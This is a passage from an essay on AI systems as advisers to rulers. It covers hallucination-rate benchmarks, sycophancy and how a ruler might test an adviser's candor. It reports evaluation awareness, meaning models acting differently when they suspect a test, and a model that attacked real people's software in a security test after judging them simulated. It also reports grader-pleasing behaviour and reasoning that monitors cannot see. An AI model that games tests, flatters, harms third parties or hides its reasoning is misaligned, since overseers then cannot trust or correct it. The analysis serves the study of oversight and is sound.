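An adviser can also mislead a ruler by guessing. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* tests AI models for this with 6,000 factual questions in six fields. A model may answer or admit that it does not know. Its "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25 percent, because it gave wrong answers to 10 of the 40 questions it did not get right.

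The leading models differ widely. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a rate of 59 percent at its highest effort setting. This does not mean that 59 percent of its answers were false. Only one other model answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 4 percent.

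A model that rarely guesses may also know less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that, on an earlier version of the test, Argon answered 50 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15 percent, compared with 63 and 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. Out of 100 questions, Argon therefore gave about 50 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and GPT-6 Astra about 63 right and 19 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, GPT-6 Astra does slightly better. If it does twice as much harm, which seems a low estimate for war plans, Argon is clearly better.

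The rate also depends heavily on the questions, since Argon's fell from 15 to 4 percent when Artificial Analysis revised the test. Guessing differs from sycophancy. A model that guesses the number of working tanks may err in either direction, as an officer with poor judgment would, whereas a sycophantic model would probably err toward the number the ruler hopes for. A model could do both if it lacked good evidence and gave the ruler's own opinion instead. A ruler would make this more likely by insisting on a yes or no, which excludes "I don't know" as an answer.

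### Testing an adviser's candor

A ruler can test whether his opinion sways an AI adviser more easily than whether it sways a general. He can give identical copies of a system the same file about a planned war, and tell one copy that he favors the war and another that he opposes it. If the first puts the chance of victory at 55 percent and the second at 40, the 15-point difference measures how much his opinion affects the forecast. He can repeat this with hundreds of files. He cannot copy a general, and if he asked the same general twice, the general would remember the first conversation.

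He can also have the system make many small forecasts, such as how many trucks will start at Monday's inspection, and compare them with the results. A system that is accurate about trucks may still be wrong about a war, but he would at least have a record to judge it by.

These tests become less useful if the model behaves differently when it recognizes them. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of episodes in a pre-release test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Testers therefore cannot assume that a model takes an imaginary war for a real one. The figure does not show that the model believed it was being tested or changed its behavior, and the test did not concern candor toward rulers.

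Suppose an adviser gives its honest view 95 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 60 percent of the time otherwise (these numbers are also invented). If it suspects a test in nine out of ten tests, it will be honest in about 92 percent of them. If it suspects a test in only a tenth of its real conversations with the ruler, it will be honest in about 64 percent of those. This gap could arise without any plotting by the adviser, if training rewarded candor in situations that looked like tests and agreement in ordinary conversations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) sees something of this tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the model as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants.

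Nobody outside the companies seems to know how large this effect is. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's study of transcripts from its behavioral tests. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from 36 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or awareness of the tests.

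A failed test is therefore more informative than a passed one. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model thinks it is in a simulation. By the same reasoning, a ruler who catches an adviser flattering him in a test should not excuse the flattery on the grounds that the war was imaginary.

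The incident also suggests that a model capable of mistaking real people for simulated ones might mistake a real war plan for an exercise, and approve risks it would otherwise have warned against. Few human advisers would pose this danger.

Reading the model's written reasoning might reveal such a mistake, but this is becoming less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could do this only for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. An AI adviser could reach a conclusion about a war without writing down any reasoning for the ruler to check.

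### When a ruler would be better informed

AI would help most when the ruler wants the truth about something that other people can measure. Saddam presumably wanted to know whether mechanics had repaired the vehicles that Qusay vouched for. He might have found out from an AI system that had access to workshop records and could send an inspector. Such a system might have helped Nasser even more, if his deputy was right that nobody at headquarters knew how many aircraft Egypt had.

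Stalin is a harder case, because even if a good system had shown him which warnings of a German attack were independent of one another, he could have dismissed its analysis as another British trick, as he did the Prague report. Such a suspicion would not be foolish, since Lamerton and Roger's experiments show how hard it is to rule out a secret loyalty in a language model. A ruler who wants to reject an unwelcome forecast will therefore always have a defensible reason.

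AI would add little to what a ruler knows if frightened officers still supplied all the data and he punished anyone who corrected it. He could even be worse off, because he might trust a computer's summary more than he trusted the officers. He might then attack with an unready army, like the ruler in the earlier example who overrated his officers' honesty.

AI could also make officers less candid. An officer who thought the army was unready would have to contradict both his superiors and a system that the ruler had paid for and perhaps praised in public. Many officers would find it safer to repeat the system's forecast, and the ruler would then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The ruler could avoid some of this by asking officers for their own estimates before they see the system's, and by promoting a few who disagreed with it and turned out to be right.
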